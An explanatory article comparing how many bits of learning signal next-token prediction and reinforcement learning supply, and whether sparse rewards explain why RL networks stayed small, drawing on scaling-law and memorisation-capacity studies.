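# Bits of learning signal and the benefit of larger models

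## What is the claim about learning signals and model size?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts in response to feedback. Training methods differ enormously in how much feedback they supply. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their training from next-token prediction, in which the model reads a text and receives a correction at every token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning (RL), a network tries actions and receives a reward, sometimes just one number at the end of a long attempt. Language models improved as they grew, and *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts GPT-4 at about a trillion parameters. The networks that learned video games and simulated robotics from reward alone mostly stayed small.

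In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that the difference in feedback between classical RL and next-token prediction explains the difference in model size. He argued that adding parameters does not meaningfully help when the rate of incoming information limits learning. Classical RL starts from a network with random parameters, so everything the network learns has to come from rewards. Millidge likened this to a trickle of water running into a cave, where digging a bigger cave gains nothing. Next-token prediction supplies far more information, and only a very large model can take it all in.

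Millidge's claim is about parameters, not compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) or data. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, and AlphaStar, its counterpart for the video game StarCraft II, both used huge amounts of compute and practice games, which Millidge considers crucial to their success. But their networks were tiny compared with today's language models, so their heavy use of compute doesn't contradict his claim. He also exempts RL on language models that already have their general training, where he thinks a few well-aimed bits can have a large effect. He calls the whole argument speculative.

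### The terms of the argument

Suppose a language model is given the words "The kettle began to" from a training text in which the next word is "whistle", and it assigns a probability of 5 per cent to "whistle" and 60 per cent to "boil". The training procedure calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have made "whistle" more likely, and adjusts the parameter accordingly. It then does the same for the next token. Every adjustment is based on the correct token, however low a probability the model gave it.

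RL from scratch is quite different. In CoinRun, one of the simple video games used as test environments in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), an agent earns 10 points if it collects the coin at the end of a level and 0 if it does not. At first the network presses buttons more or less at random. A policy-gradient method, the easiest kind of RL to describe, has the network play many episodes (complete attempts) and then makes the actions in the successful ones more likely. The reward does not indicate which jump mattered, or what the agent should have done instead in a failed episode. Useful actions stand out only because, over many episodes, they occur more often in the successful ones.

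StarPilot, a shooter from the same collection, gives feedback more often, with a point for each enemy destroyed. A signal is dense if feedback comes at every step or token, and sparse if it comes only once after many steps. StarPilot's signal falls somewhere between.

Reward training applies RL to a language model already trained on next-token prediction. The model receives a mathematics problem and writes out its working, perhaps thousands of tokens, followed by an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution. If they match, the update makes the tokens of that attempt slightly more likely. The signal is as sparse as in CoinRun, but this model has already learned a good deal of language and mathematics, so some of its attempts succeed from the beginning.

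These signals are compared in bits. One bit is the information gained from learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Learning which of four equally likely answers is correct gives two bits, and learning which of ten gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3. The more likely an outcome was, the less information it gives, so an agent that almost never reaches the coin gains very little from one more failure.

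The straight line y = wx + b has two parameters, w and b, and training it means finding values for both that fit the data. Model size means the number of parameters, unless stated otherwise.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to model size, data and compute. One common kind gives the compute-optimal model size, meaning the size that performs best for a fixed budget of training compute:

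N = a · C^b

Here N is the number of parameters, C the compute, b the exponent and a the coefficient. If b is 0.5, the best model becomes ten times larger when compute increases a hundredfold. The coefficient sets the starting level for that growth. If two domains had the same exponent but a was a hundred times smaller in one, the best models in both would grow at the same rate, but that domain's would always be a hundredth the size for the same compute. This distinction matters later because small networks may work best in a field today either because larger ones never help there or because the field has a low coefficient.

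### Where the idea comes from

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook AI Research, made the argument famous in 2016 by ranking learning methods by how much feedback each sample provides. The ranking appears in the slides for *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017). In pure RL, the machine predicts an occasional reward, which provides a few bits for some samples. In supervised learning, it predicts a label or a few numbers provided by a human, for 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. In unsupervised or predictive learning, it predicts any part of its input from the rest, such as the next frames of a video, for millions of bits per sample. LeCun compared the three to a cake, with predictive learning as the sponge, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry.

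The same slides also link feedback to model size: "The more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be." Millidge made nearly the same claim nine years later. LeCun cautioned, however, that the millions of bits from prediction are unreliable. Much of what happens in the next frame of a video is unpredictable detail, and a raw count of bits includes all of it.

LeCun (2019) renamed the sponge self-supervised learning and kept the order the same. Peng (2019), in *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, recounts how the roboticist Pieter Abbeel answered the cake analogy with a technique that treats whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal. A failed attempt to reach one spot then counts as a successful attempt to reach another, and so yields a reward signal. How sparse the signal is therefore depends on the learning method as well as the task.

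LeCun's slides quote Geoffrey Hinton for the underlying arithmetic. Hinton reasoned that a brain has about 10^14 synapses and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so setting the synapses takes about 10^5 constraints per second. He thought only perception could supply that many. LeCun says Hinton had been making this point since the late 1970s.

An early printed version of the claim appears in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*, by Hinton, Revow and Dayan, from the mid-1990s. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries log₂ 10 bits, so the labels of their 7,000 training images carried about 23,000 bits in total. They argued that this severely limits the number of free parameters in a network that learns only to output the label. They instead trained models to reconstruct the images. Every pixel then acts as a constraint, and the same 7,000 images were enough to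 fit 384,000 parameters, about sixteen for each bit of label. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, drew the general conclusion that large networks need a lot of labelled data to do well on new cases.

Hinton's older argument was about overfitting. A network with far more parameters than bits of constraint can memorise its training labels and then do badly on anything new, so an oversized network would be harmful. Millidge makes the milder claim that the extra parameters are wasted.

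Hinton's later work complicates the harmful version. For *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of 60 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They estimated that each image's label supplied 10 bits of constraint, which makes 12 million bits, or one for every five parameters. They reported that this was too little to prevent considerable overfitting, which they reduced by adding shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and by using dropout, which switches off random units during training. A variant of the network won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The copies added no new labels, but they did provide the information that mirroring a picture doesn't change its category, so a count of label bits understates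 the information available to the network.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) restate the argument for RL as a ratio of feedback to parameters in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. A sparse reward after a long series of observations provides very little feedback per parameter, so at first glance very large RL networks seem like they should be hard to train. They credit LeCun's 2016 talk with the conventional wisdom that large systems should be trained mainly by self-supervision, with RL kept for the final stage.

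### Three questions inside the claim

The path from "few bits" to "small network" runs through three separate questions, and discussions of the subject often treat them as one.

How much a learning signal can teach depends only on the information it contains, not on the network being trained. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts next-token prediction, which provides a token's worth of information for each token processed, with pass-or-fail RL, which may provide a single bit after thousands or even millions of tokens. These figures are upper limits, according to the same article, and a model may extract much less than the signal contains. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a program runs is nearly always relevant to someone who wants a working program, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever is.

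The clearest evidence on how many parameters are needed to store what a model learns in fine-tuning comes from LoRA, a method that freezes a pretrained model's own parameters and trains only small added matrices, whose rank determines how many parameters they have. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, these matrices have enough capacity for datasets of the size typical in later-stage training, but they fall behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets that resemble pretraining. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library that trains language models, explains that a low rank is enough for policy-gradient methods because they extract roughly one bit per episode. However, the added matrices modify a large model, so this evidence does not show that a small model could have made use of the same change.

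**Does a larger network learn better from the same signal?** It might, even when a smaller one has more than enough capacity for the solution. *NFQ2.0* (2025) gives an example from CartPole, a classic exercise in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to swing up a pole and balance it. A network with two layers of 20 units ended up performing about as well as larger ones, so it could evidently hold the solution, but it learned significantly more slowly and explored more randomly along the way. Two runs on a toy problem prove little about large models, but they do show that a network big enough to hold a solution can still learn it more slowly than a larger one.

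Millidge concludes from the amount of information in the learning signal that more parameters would not have made learning easier in classical RL. This assumes that parameters are useful mainly as storage space. If a bigger network also learns faster from each reward, or generalises better from the same handful of successes, then the bit count alone is not enough to determine how big the network should be. The conclusion could still be true, but supporting it would require experiments that vary the size of the network and hold the reward fixed.

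### Other explanations for small RL networks

Scarce signal is one of several possible explanations. Wang and colleagues note that networks for non-visual RL tasks typically have two to five layers, and they list obstacles that researchers have investigated: sparse data, unstable training, parameters that end up unused, and a gradual loss of the network's ability to keep learning.

If larger networks don't help because the agent gets too little learning signal, they should start to help when it gets more feedback, for instance from denser rewards or an added prediction task. Better optimisation with the same sparse reward should make little difference to them.

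Instability would work through a different mechanism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes the difficulty of RL with neural networks to changing data, moving targets, and errors that cause further errors. The data change because the agent's own behaviour produces them. The targets move because many RL methods train a network towards estimates that the network itself helped to compute, so its errors can become part of later targets. If instability is the problem, a large network might fail even when the reward carries plenty of information, and the fix would be a more stable training procedure.

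Experiments that only enlarge a standard agent cannot distinguish between these two accounts. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that adding parameters to TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, and to several of its variants did not consistently improve performance on a simulated humanoid. Either a shortage of bits or unstable training would produce that result.

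The remaining explanation is that larger models do help in RL, given enough compute. Hilton and colleagues trained agents from scratch on three Procgen games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a toy digit-labelling task. They found that the compute-optimal model size grows as a power law in compute, much as it does for models that generate text or images. Outside the toy task, the optimal RL model was consistently smaller than the optimal generative model at equal compute, in some cases by multiple orders of magnitude. The clear difference is in the coefficient a of the formula above. They suspect the cause is horizon length, the number of steps over which a method credits earlier actions for later reward, because a longer horizon makes it harder to tell which action led to which reward. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning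 Model*, found that the playing strength of AlphaZero agents on two board games also grows as a power law in the number of parameters, provided compute is not the bottleneck. If results like these hold generally, classical RL agents stayed small because small networks were the best use of the compute available at the time, and more compute would have justified larger networks even if rewards were just as sparse.

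## How many bits does each training signal carry?

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) credits the standard comparison of the two signals to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the philosopher Toby Ord. Patel counts bits per training sample, while Ord counts them per token, which also accounts for the compute needed to generate long attempts.

### Labels against pass-or-fail results

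Patel simplifies the problem by assuming the answer is a single token, so the pass rate p is the probability that the model produces the correct token.

In next-token prediction, the training text reveals the correct token. Each halving of an outcome's probability adds one bit to the information it carries, so a label to which the model gave probability p carries

−log₂ p bits.

In RL the model has to guess a token, and it learns only whether the guess was right. A success identifies the correct token, so it carries −log₂ p bits, exactly as much as the label. But successes come only a fraction p of the time. The rest of the time the model fails, and a failure carries −log₂(1−p) bits, which is very little if failure was likely anyway. Weighting each result by how often it occurs gives the average:

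H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

In the kettle example, the model gave "whistle" a probability of 5 per cent, so the label carries 4.3 bits. If the model instead had to guess and was told only whether it was right, one guess in twenty would be right and provide the same 4.3 bits. The other nineteen would be wrong and provide 0.07 bits each, so the average would be 0.29 bits per guess.

| Pass rate | Bits from the label | Average bits from pass or fail |
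|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts at the top of the table, where the label carries about 90,000 times as much information as the result of a guess.

RL appears to overtake next-token prediction in the bottom row only because the label column covers just the case in which the model's favoured token is correct, while the last column averages over success and failure. When both are averaged, RL no longer appears ahead. Suppose the model gives "boil" 60 per cent, "steam" 35 per cent and "whistle" 5 per cent, and that these probabilities are accurate. The label then carries 1.19 bits on average, and the result of a guess carries 0.92. The label never carries less information on average than the result, because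 anyone who knows the correct token can work out whether the guess was right. With only two possible answers, the two signals carry the same amount, because a wrong guess reveals the correct answer.

Patel plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as much room as the range from 0.1 to 1. A model that starts with a pass rate near zero has to improve through every factor of ten, and Patel assumes that each one takes about the same amount of compute. Four of the five factors of ten between 1 in 100,000 and 1 lie below a pass rate of 0.1, where a result carries less than half a bit. RL compares quite well on a linear scale, since a result carries at least 0.47 bits anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

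That assumption is less well supported than the two formulas. Patel bases it on the power laws found in scaling studies, but if the pass rate followed a power law in compute, each tenfold improvement would multiply the compute by the same factor, not add the same amount. At high pass rates, the error rate may also be a better measure of progress. Going from 90 to 99 per cent can be as hard as reaching 90, and a logarithmic plot of error rates would stretch the high end of the scale instead of the low end. RL also gets little information at high pass rates, with only 0.08 bits per result at 99 per cent. Ord notes that this could be a problem for training models to be more than 99 per cent reliable, as many practical uses require.

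### Bits per token

Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, estimates how many bits a model can learn from each token in pretraining. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so identifying the next token takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. A model that knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn from the next one. Once it can also use the preceding text, about 3 bits are left, and Ord thinks the figure stays there for most of pretraining.

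Ord's figures for RL depend on the length of an attempt. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. One pass-or-fail result for every 10,000 tokens or more gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks lower the maximum further. The research group METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens, including input, for each task in a set of software problems. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such an attempt needs about a million output tokens, so each token carries at most a millionth of a bit.

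These ceilings are roughly 30,000 and 3 million times lower than the 3 bits per token in pretraining. The gap per hour of computing is even wider because, as Millidge points out, hardware is much less efficient at generating a long text one token at a time than at processing existing text.

All these numbers are ceilings, as Ord stresses, and the pretraining figure in particular includes a good deal that no model can turn into skill. If q is the true probability of each possible next token and p is the model's, the average surprise splits into two parts:

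−Σ q log₂ p = −Σ q log₂ q + Σ q log₂(q/p).

The model's loss has two parts, the unpredictability of the text itself and the model's remaining error, and only the error shrinks as the model improves. If a story introduces a character's brother as Daniel, the name may carry eight bits, but memorising it would not help the model name the brother in the next story. LeCun's caution about video frames therefore applies to text as well, because some of the 3 bits are noise, and the share of noise grows as the model improves.

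### Why policy gradients are said to learn O(1) bits

Thinking Machines put the contrast in terms of whole episodes. Supervised learning provides a number of bits that grows with the number of tokens, while policy-gradient methods provide O(1) bits, meaning an amount that does not grow with the length of the episode. The reason lies in the form of the update. For a problem x and an attempt made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the simplest version is

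g = A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here π is the probability that the model gives to each token, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make that token more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The usual set-up for language models, also described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assigns one number as the reward for a prompt and its completion together.

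Only A depends on the correct answer; everything inside the sum can be calculated from the model and its own text. The update may have billions of components, but A scales them all together, so the update can contain no more information about the answer than the reward does. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit on average. A single very surprising success can carry more, as the table implies, but such successes are correspondingly rare.

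*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarises a more general derivation by Yingru Li. With one advantage per episode, the signal carries at most log₂ B bits, where B is the batch size. With a separate advantage at each step, the limit rises to H(r), the entropy of the rewards. For a batch of 256, log₂ B is 8, so O(1) does not mean exactly one bit. The single-advantage limit does not depend on the length of the episode.

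Reward training usually samples several attempts at each problem. Thinking Machines counts one bit per attempt, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) similarly allows k · H(R) bits per problem, where k is the number of attempts and H(R) is the entropy of one attempt's result.

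For problems with a single correct final answer, both counts are too high. Suppose eight attempts produce the answer 36 five times, 34 twice and 18 once. Attempts with the same answer must pass or fail together, so only four patterns of results are possible: 36 is right, 34 is right, 18 is right, or none of them is. The results therefore carry at most 2 bits, not 8. In general, M distinct answers allow M + 1 patterns and so at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Even if all 32 attempts in the Thinking Machines example gave different answers, each problem would supply little more than 5 bits, and the whole run about 50,000. The limit is looser for programming tasks, because different programs can pass the same tests.

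A reward with more than two levels can carry more than one bit. Ord notes that a reward given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Giving partial credit does not guarantee that a model learns more from RL. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses failures in the training of other models, and a program awards partial marks. The untrained base model scored 0.311 on the hard tasks. Fine-tuning on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the score to 0.785. Fifteen steps of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares attempts within a group, raised the base model's score only to 0.314, though such a short trial is weak evidence about what longer training would achieve. They then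 ran 60 steps to see what RL could add to the demonstrations. The gain was 0.22 points on familiar kinds of task, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones.

**Rewards during the episode.** Much of classical RL gives rewards throughout the episode, so the one-bit description does not fit it. In StarPilot, the shooter described earlier, the agent earns points as it plays. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent has a 5 per cent chance of destroying an enemy at each, every step carries up to 0.29 bits and the episode up to about 290. The figure per step is about a tenth of the 3 bits per token in pretraining. Millidge's picture of a trickle therefore fits games like CoinRun, which give a single reward at the end, much better than games with frequent points.

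Some of those bits reflect luck, though. An agent may destroy more enemies simply because more of them flew into its path. *Policy Information Capacity* offers a way to set luck aside, by measuring the mutual information between an agent's parameters and its total reward:

I(Θ; R) = H(R) − H(R | Θ).

The first term is the overall uncertainty about the reward R. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know the parameters Θ. If good and bad policies get the same distribution of scores, the difference between the two terms is zero, however varied the scores are.

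**Learned value estimates.** Many RL methods train a second network, or a second output of the same one, to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. This gives the agent feedback at every step, even when the game gives no reward. For example, an agent might complete a CoinRun level 30 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for success. After a difficult jump, its predicted chance of success rises to 60 per cent, and it then reaches the coin. The jump gets a credit of 0.3 and the rest of the route gets 0.4. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the actual reward of 1 and the original expectation of 0.3.

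The estimates thus divide one surprise among the steps that led to it. They are learned from rewards in earlier episodes, so they can make better use of those rewards but contain no other information about success. The same is true of methods that divide the reward without a value network. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) describes one for language models, which uses the later part of the model's own attempt to decide how much credit each token should get. This method saves compute because it needs only one attempt per problem, while the GRPO set-up it is compared with needs eight, but the check on the answer is still the only outside information.

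### From available bits to learned bits

Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that improves the result, often extracts far fewer bits than the ceiling. GRPO, for example, computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. With a pass rate of 0.1, eight independent attempts all fail 43 per cent of the time. That outcome carries 1.2 bits of information, but the update does not use them. With a pass rate of 0.01, all eight fail about 92 per cent of the time.

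Low pass rates also make the updates noisy. In a batch of 1,000 attempts with a pass rate of 0.5, there are about 500 successes, with a standard deviation of 16, so successive batches push the parameters in much the same direction. If the pass rate is 1 in 1,000, a batch has one success on average, and 37 per cent of batches have none. When a success occurs, it dominates the update, which reinforces thousands of incidental choices in that attempt along with whatever made it succeed. Separating the two would take many more successes. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

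Longer attempts make the problem worse, because the same advantage multiplies the contribution of every token. The variance of the sum over T tokens grows in proportion to T if their contributions vary independently, and can grow as fast as T² if they tend to vary together.

Experiments with language models fit this account. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, which produced a target sequence 0.0, 0.3 and 8 per cent of the time before RL. Only the version that started at 8 per cent learned the target, producing it more than 90 per cent of the time after RL. By the formula above, a result at 8 per cent carries 0.40 bits, about fourteen times as much as at 0.3 per cent. The three versions had also been fine-tuned differently, which could have affected the outcome.

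The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests the bit count more directly, with a much simpler experiment. In each of 60 training runs, a tiny network had to memorise one number between 1 and N. With the correct number as a label, it needed two episodes whatever the size of N. With only a pass-or-fail reward, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500.

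Patel's formula predicts the gap much better than the post's explanation, which compares log₂ N bits for the label with one bit for the reward. For N = 100, the post's explanation predicts a factor of 6.6, but the measured factor was about 65. Under Patel's formula, a guess among 100 equally likely numbers has a pass rate of 1 in 100, so its result carries only 0.08 bits, and the predicted factor is about 82. For N = 10, the formula predicts 7 against a measured 9.5, and for N = 500 it predicts 430 against 300. The pass rate changes as the network learns, so exact agreement would be surprising.

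The same experiment included a reward based on the distance between the guess and the target. In principle this is far more informative than pass or fail, since the exact distance leaves at most two possible numbers. But with this training procedure, the network learned worse from it than from pass or fail. It needed about 7,000 episodes for N = 10, and for larger N it had not succeeded after 10,000. The post attributes this to the partial credit for near misses, which let the network collect reward without finding the number.

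These results come from a toy problem and a very small network. In a follow-up with a billion-parameter language model, only 3 of 120 runs reached the target, with labels as well as rewards, and the post attributes the failure to poor training settings. The toy experiment supports the formula for pure guessing, where nothing learned from one wrong answer helps with the next. It provides little evidence about mathematics or programming, where successful attempts have a lot in common.

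### Bits that help with the task

Some of the information that training stores in a model's parameters may not concern the task. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how many bits a fine-tuned model could save when encoding its training answers, beyond what it saves on comparable answers it has never seen. The figure for GRPO was above zero, which means that RL stored information specific to its training examples. This happened because the model could already answer most of the questions, so GRPO repeatedly rewarded the same answers. Each rewarded attempt contains a full answer, and the update makes all its tokens more likely. An update can therefore store more than one bit of the model's own text in the parameters, even though the reward reveals at most one bit about success.

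Morris and colleagues regard most of that text as noise for the task. They argue that RL can filter it out, because features that contribute to success keep turning up in rewarded attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel over many samples. A demonstration doesn't show which features matter, so the model has to treat the essential step in a proof and the author's taste in phrasing as equally important.

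Millidge makes the same point about the signal-to-noise ratio and uses it to explain why reward training works so quickly, sometimes with strong gains in as few as ten steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by RL without prior demonstrations, sampled 512 attempts per step, so ten steps gave it up to 5,120 bits. If a model already tries about a thousand strategies, ten bits are in principle enough to identify the best one, provided each bit rules out half of the remaining strategies.

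A careful count of bits does not predict that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts will beat RL, which weakens part of Millidge's evidence. He says that counting bits would predict much better results from fine-tuning, because it gives the model a correction at every token, but he reports that the results are worse in practice. However, the model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information about each one is that it passed. That provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the pass rate, and finding a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so fine-tuning gets −p log₂ p bits per attempt. This is only the first term of H(p), because fine-tuning on successes discards the information in the failures. At a pass rate of 0.1, it keeps 0.33 of the available 0.47 bits.

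Such fine-tuning does poorly, as the bit count would lead one to expect, so its results are not separate evidence that RL's bits are of higher quality. A fairer test would compare rewards with demonstrations from an outside source. Sagtani and Garg made this comparison, and the demonstrations did much better. Millidge limits his claim to changes that are only a few bits away from what the model can already do. Learning a language from scratch takes far more information than rewards can supply, so he thinks RL on language models depends on pretraining to provide a reasonable pass rate first.

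## Do few bits of signal mean that a small model is enough?

The bit counts do not settle how large a network should be without some further steps. Written out, the storage argument runs:

1. Over a whole training run, the signal supplies at most B bits.
2. A network can store about c bits in each parameter.
3. So B/c parameters have room for everything the signal taught.
4. So a network with more than B/c parameters learns no better.

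Calculating B/c takes only two numbers, but the final step also requires assuming that parameters are useful only for storage.

### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured c with biographies of imaginary people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so they knew that the facts contained about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million people and calculated from each model's errors how many bits it must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. A model with at least B/1.8 parameters learned B bits of facts almost perfectly, which is good evidence for the B/c rule.

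The capacity also depends on how often each fact is repeated in training and how much junk surrounds it, though. It fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. At that level of repetition, adding seven junk tokens for every useful one cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20, but the reduction was only a factor of 1.3 when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times. This may matter for reward training, where a successful attempt contains a lot of text that had nothing to do with its success.

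In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised because they contain no patterns. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount that a model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. On average, models stored 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the memory for each parameter increased capacity by only 9 per cent. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss a better way to store the data.

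The usual range is 2 to 4 bits per parameter, as in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). However, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the random-data method to very small networks that output one label per example, and got only 0.785 bits per parameter. So c is uncertain by about a factor of five.

### The arithmetic for two training runs

Thinking Machines applied the storage argument to their run on 10,000 mathematics problems, which supplied at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Rank-1 LoRA, the smallest version, adds 3 million trainable parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the second example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits.

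| Bits stored per parameter | Parameters needed for 320,000 bits | Parameters needed for 5.3 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | 408,000 | 6.8 million |
| 2 | 160,000 | 2.7 million |
| 3.6 | 89,000 | 1.5 million |

At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 matrices could hold 6 million bits, about 19 times what the mathematics run could supply. The true margin is wider because attempts with the same answer pass or fail together, which lowers that run's limit to about 50,000 bits. If every DeepSeek question had a single correct answer, the same reasoning would limit the signal to log₂ 17, or 4.1, bits per question and 1.4 million bits in total. For any plausible value of c, what the models learned from the rewards would fit into a few million parameters. Thinking Machines also found that rank-1 LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning in its reward-training experiments.

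The calculation is less reliable for agents that learn from scratch, which are the agents Millidge wants to explain. When a language model works on a mathematics problem, it writes the attempt itself, and the verdict is the only outside information about how good the attempt was. An agent playing CoinRun also receives images from the game. Its policy-gradient update depends on those images as well as on the reward, and the network has to learn from them what a wall or a gap looks like. Thinking Machines' derivation limits how much an update can reveal about the reward function, but not how much it can reveal about the rest of the game. An advantage of zero still cancels the policy-gradient update, but when the advantage isn't zero, the update can carry more than one bit. Counting reward bits alone may therefore underestimate what a game-playing network needs to store.

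### Ord's check on GPT-4

Ord used a similar calculation to test his estimate that pretraining offers about 3 bits of signal per token. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he assumed that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits of memory, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That gives about 3 bits of capacity per token, the same as his estimate of the signal. Ord was surprised that the two matched so closely, and guessed that inefficiency in learning from the signal roughly cancelled inefficiency in storing it.

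The match disappears if measured capacity replaces raw memory, because Ord's figure amounts to 30 bits per parameter:

- At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could store 2 × 10¹² bits, or 0.2 bits per training token.
- At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 0.36 bits per token.

The answer falls by a factor of 8 to 15, so GPT-4 had room for only 7 to 12 per cent of the signal that Ord estimated. Thinking Machines puts the typical loss on language-model datasets closer to 1 bit per token, which would raise the share to 20 to 36 per cent. On either figure, GPT-4 could still have learned most of what was worth learning, because part of the signal is unpredictable detail, and a rule of grammar has to be stored only once even though it helps with millions of tokens.

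Ord's broader comparison with RL still holds after the correction. At 0.2 to 0.36 bits per token for pretraining, the gap between pretraining and RL shrinks from a factor of about 30,000 to between 2,000 and 3,600 for long reasoning problems, and from 3 million to between 200,000 and 360,000 for long software tasks. Ord notes that pretraining would fall below his ceiling for the longest tasks only if models ended up with less than one bit of real information per 100,000 parameters.

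Storing 3 bits for each of GPT-4's training tokens would take 8 to 15 trillion parameters, so pretraining could fill a much larger model, while the rewards in the mathematics run would not fill the smallest LoRA. This contrast makes the storage argument appealing, but whether a network's unused capacity is useless remains an open question.

### When spare capacity helps

For the imaginary biographies, a small model is nearly enough. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that once a model has stored every fact in a fixed set, a larger one can't store any more of them. But one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so their data contain nothing to generalise. Most tasks worth learning are different, because the aim is to do well on cases that were not in the training data.

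A network of size B/c, with exactly enough room to memorise its data, may even be a bad target, because it would be close to the size at which performance on new text is worst. When Morris and colleagues moved from random strings to real text, performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer memorise each sample separately has to find patterns that the samples share.

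**Speed.** Spare capacity makes even pure memorisation faster. Song and Ye trained networks of various sizes on random labels and found that the number of passes through the data depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

passes ≈ 12 · exp(11.1 f).

By this formula, a network with twice the necessary capacity (f = 0.5) needs about 3,100 passes and one with ten times the necessary capacity needs about 37, although both can hold the data.

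They also measured how quickly networks generalise, using division in modular arithmetic. For the prime 97, a network trained on half of the possible divisions and had to work out the rest. The 4,656 training answers contain about 31,000 bits, so by Song and Ye's estimate of c, 39,000 parameters were enough to memorise them. The time to generalise kept falling as networks grew well beyond that size, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. Every network in a given test saw the same examples, so the results show that larger networks generalised faster, but not that they needed fewer examples.

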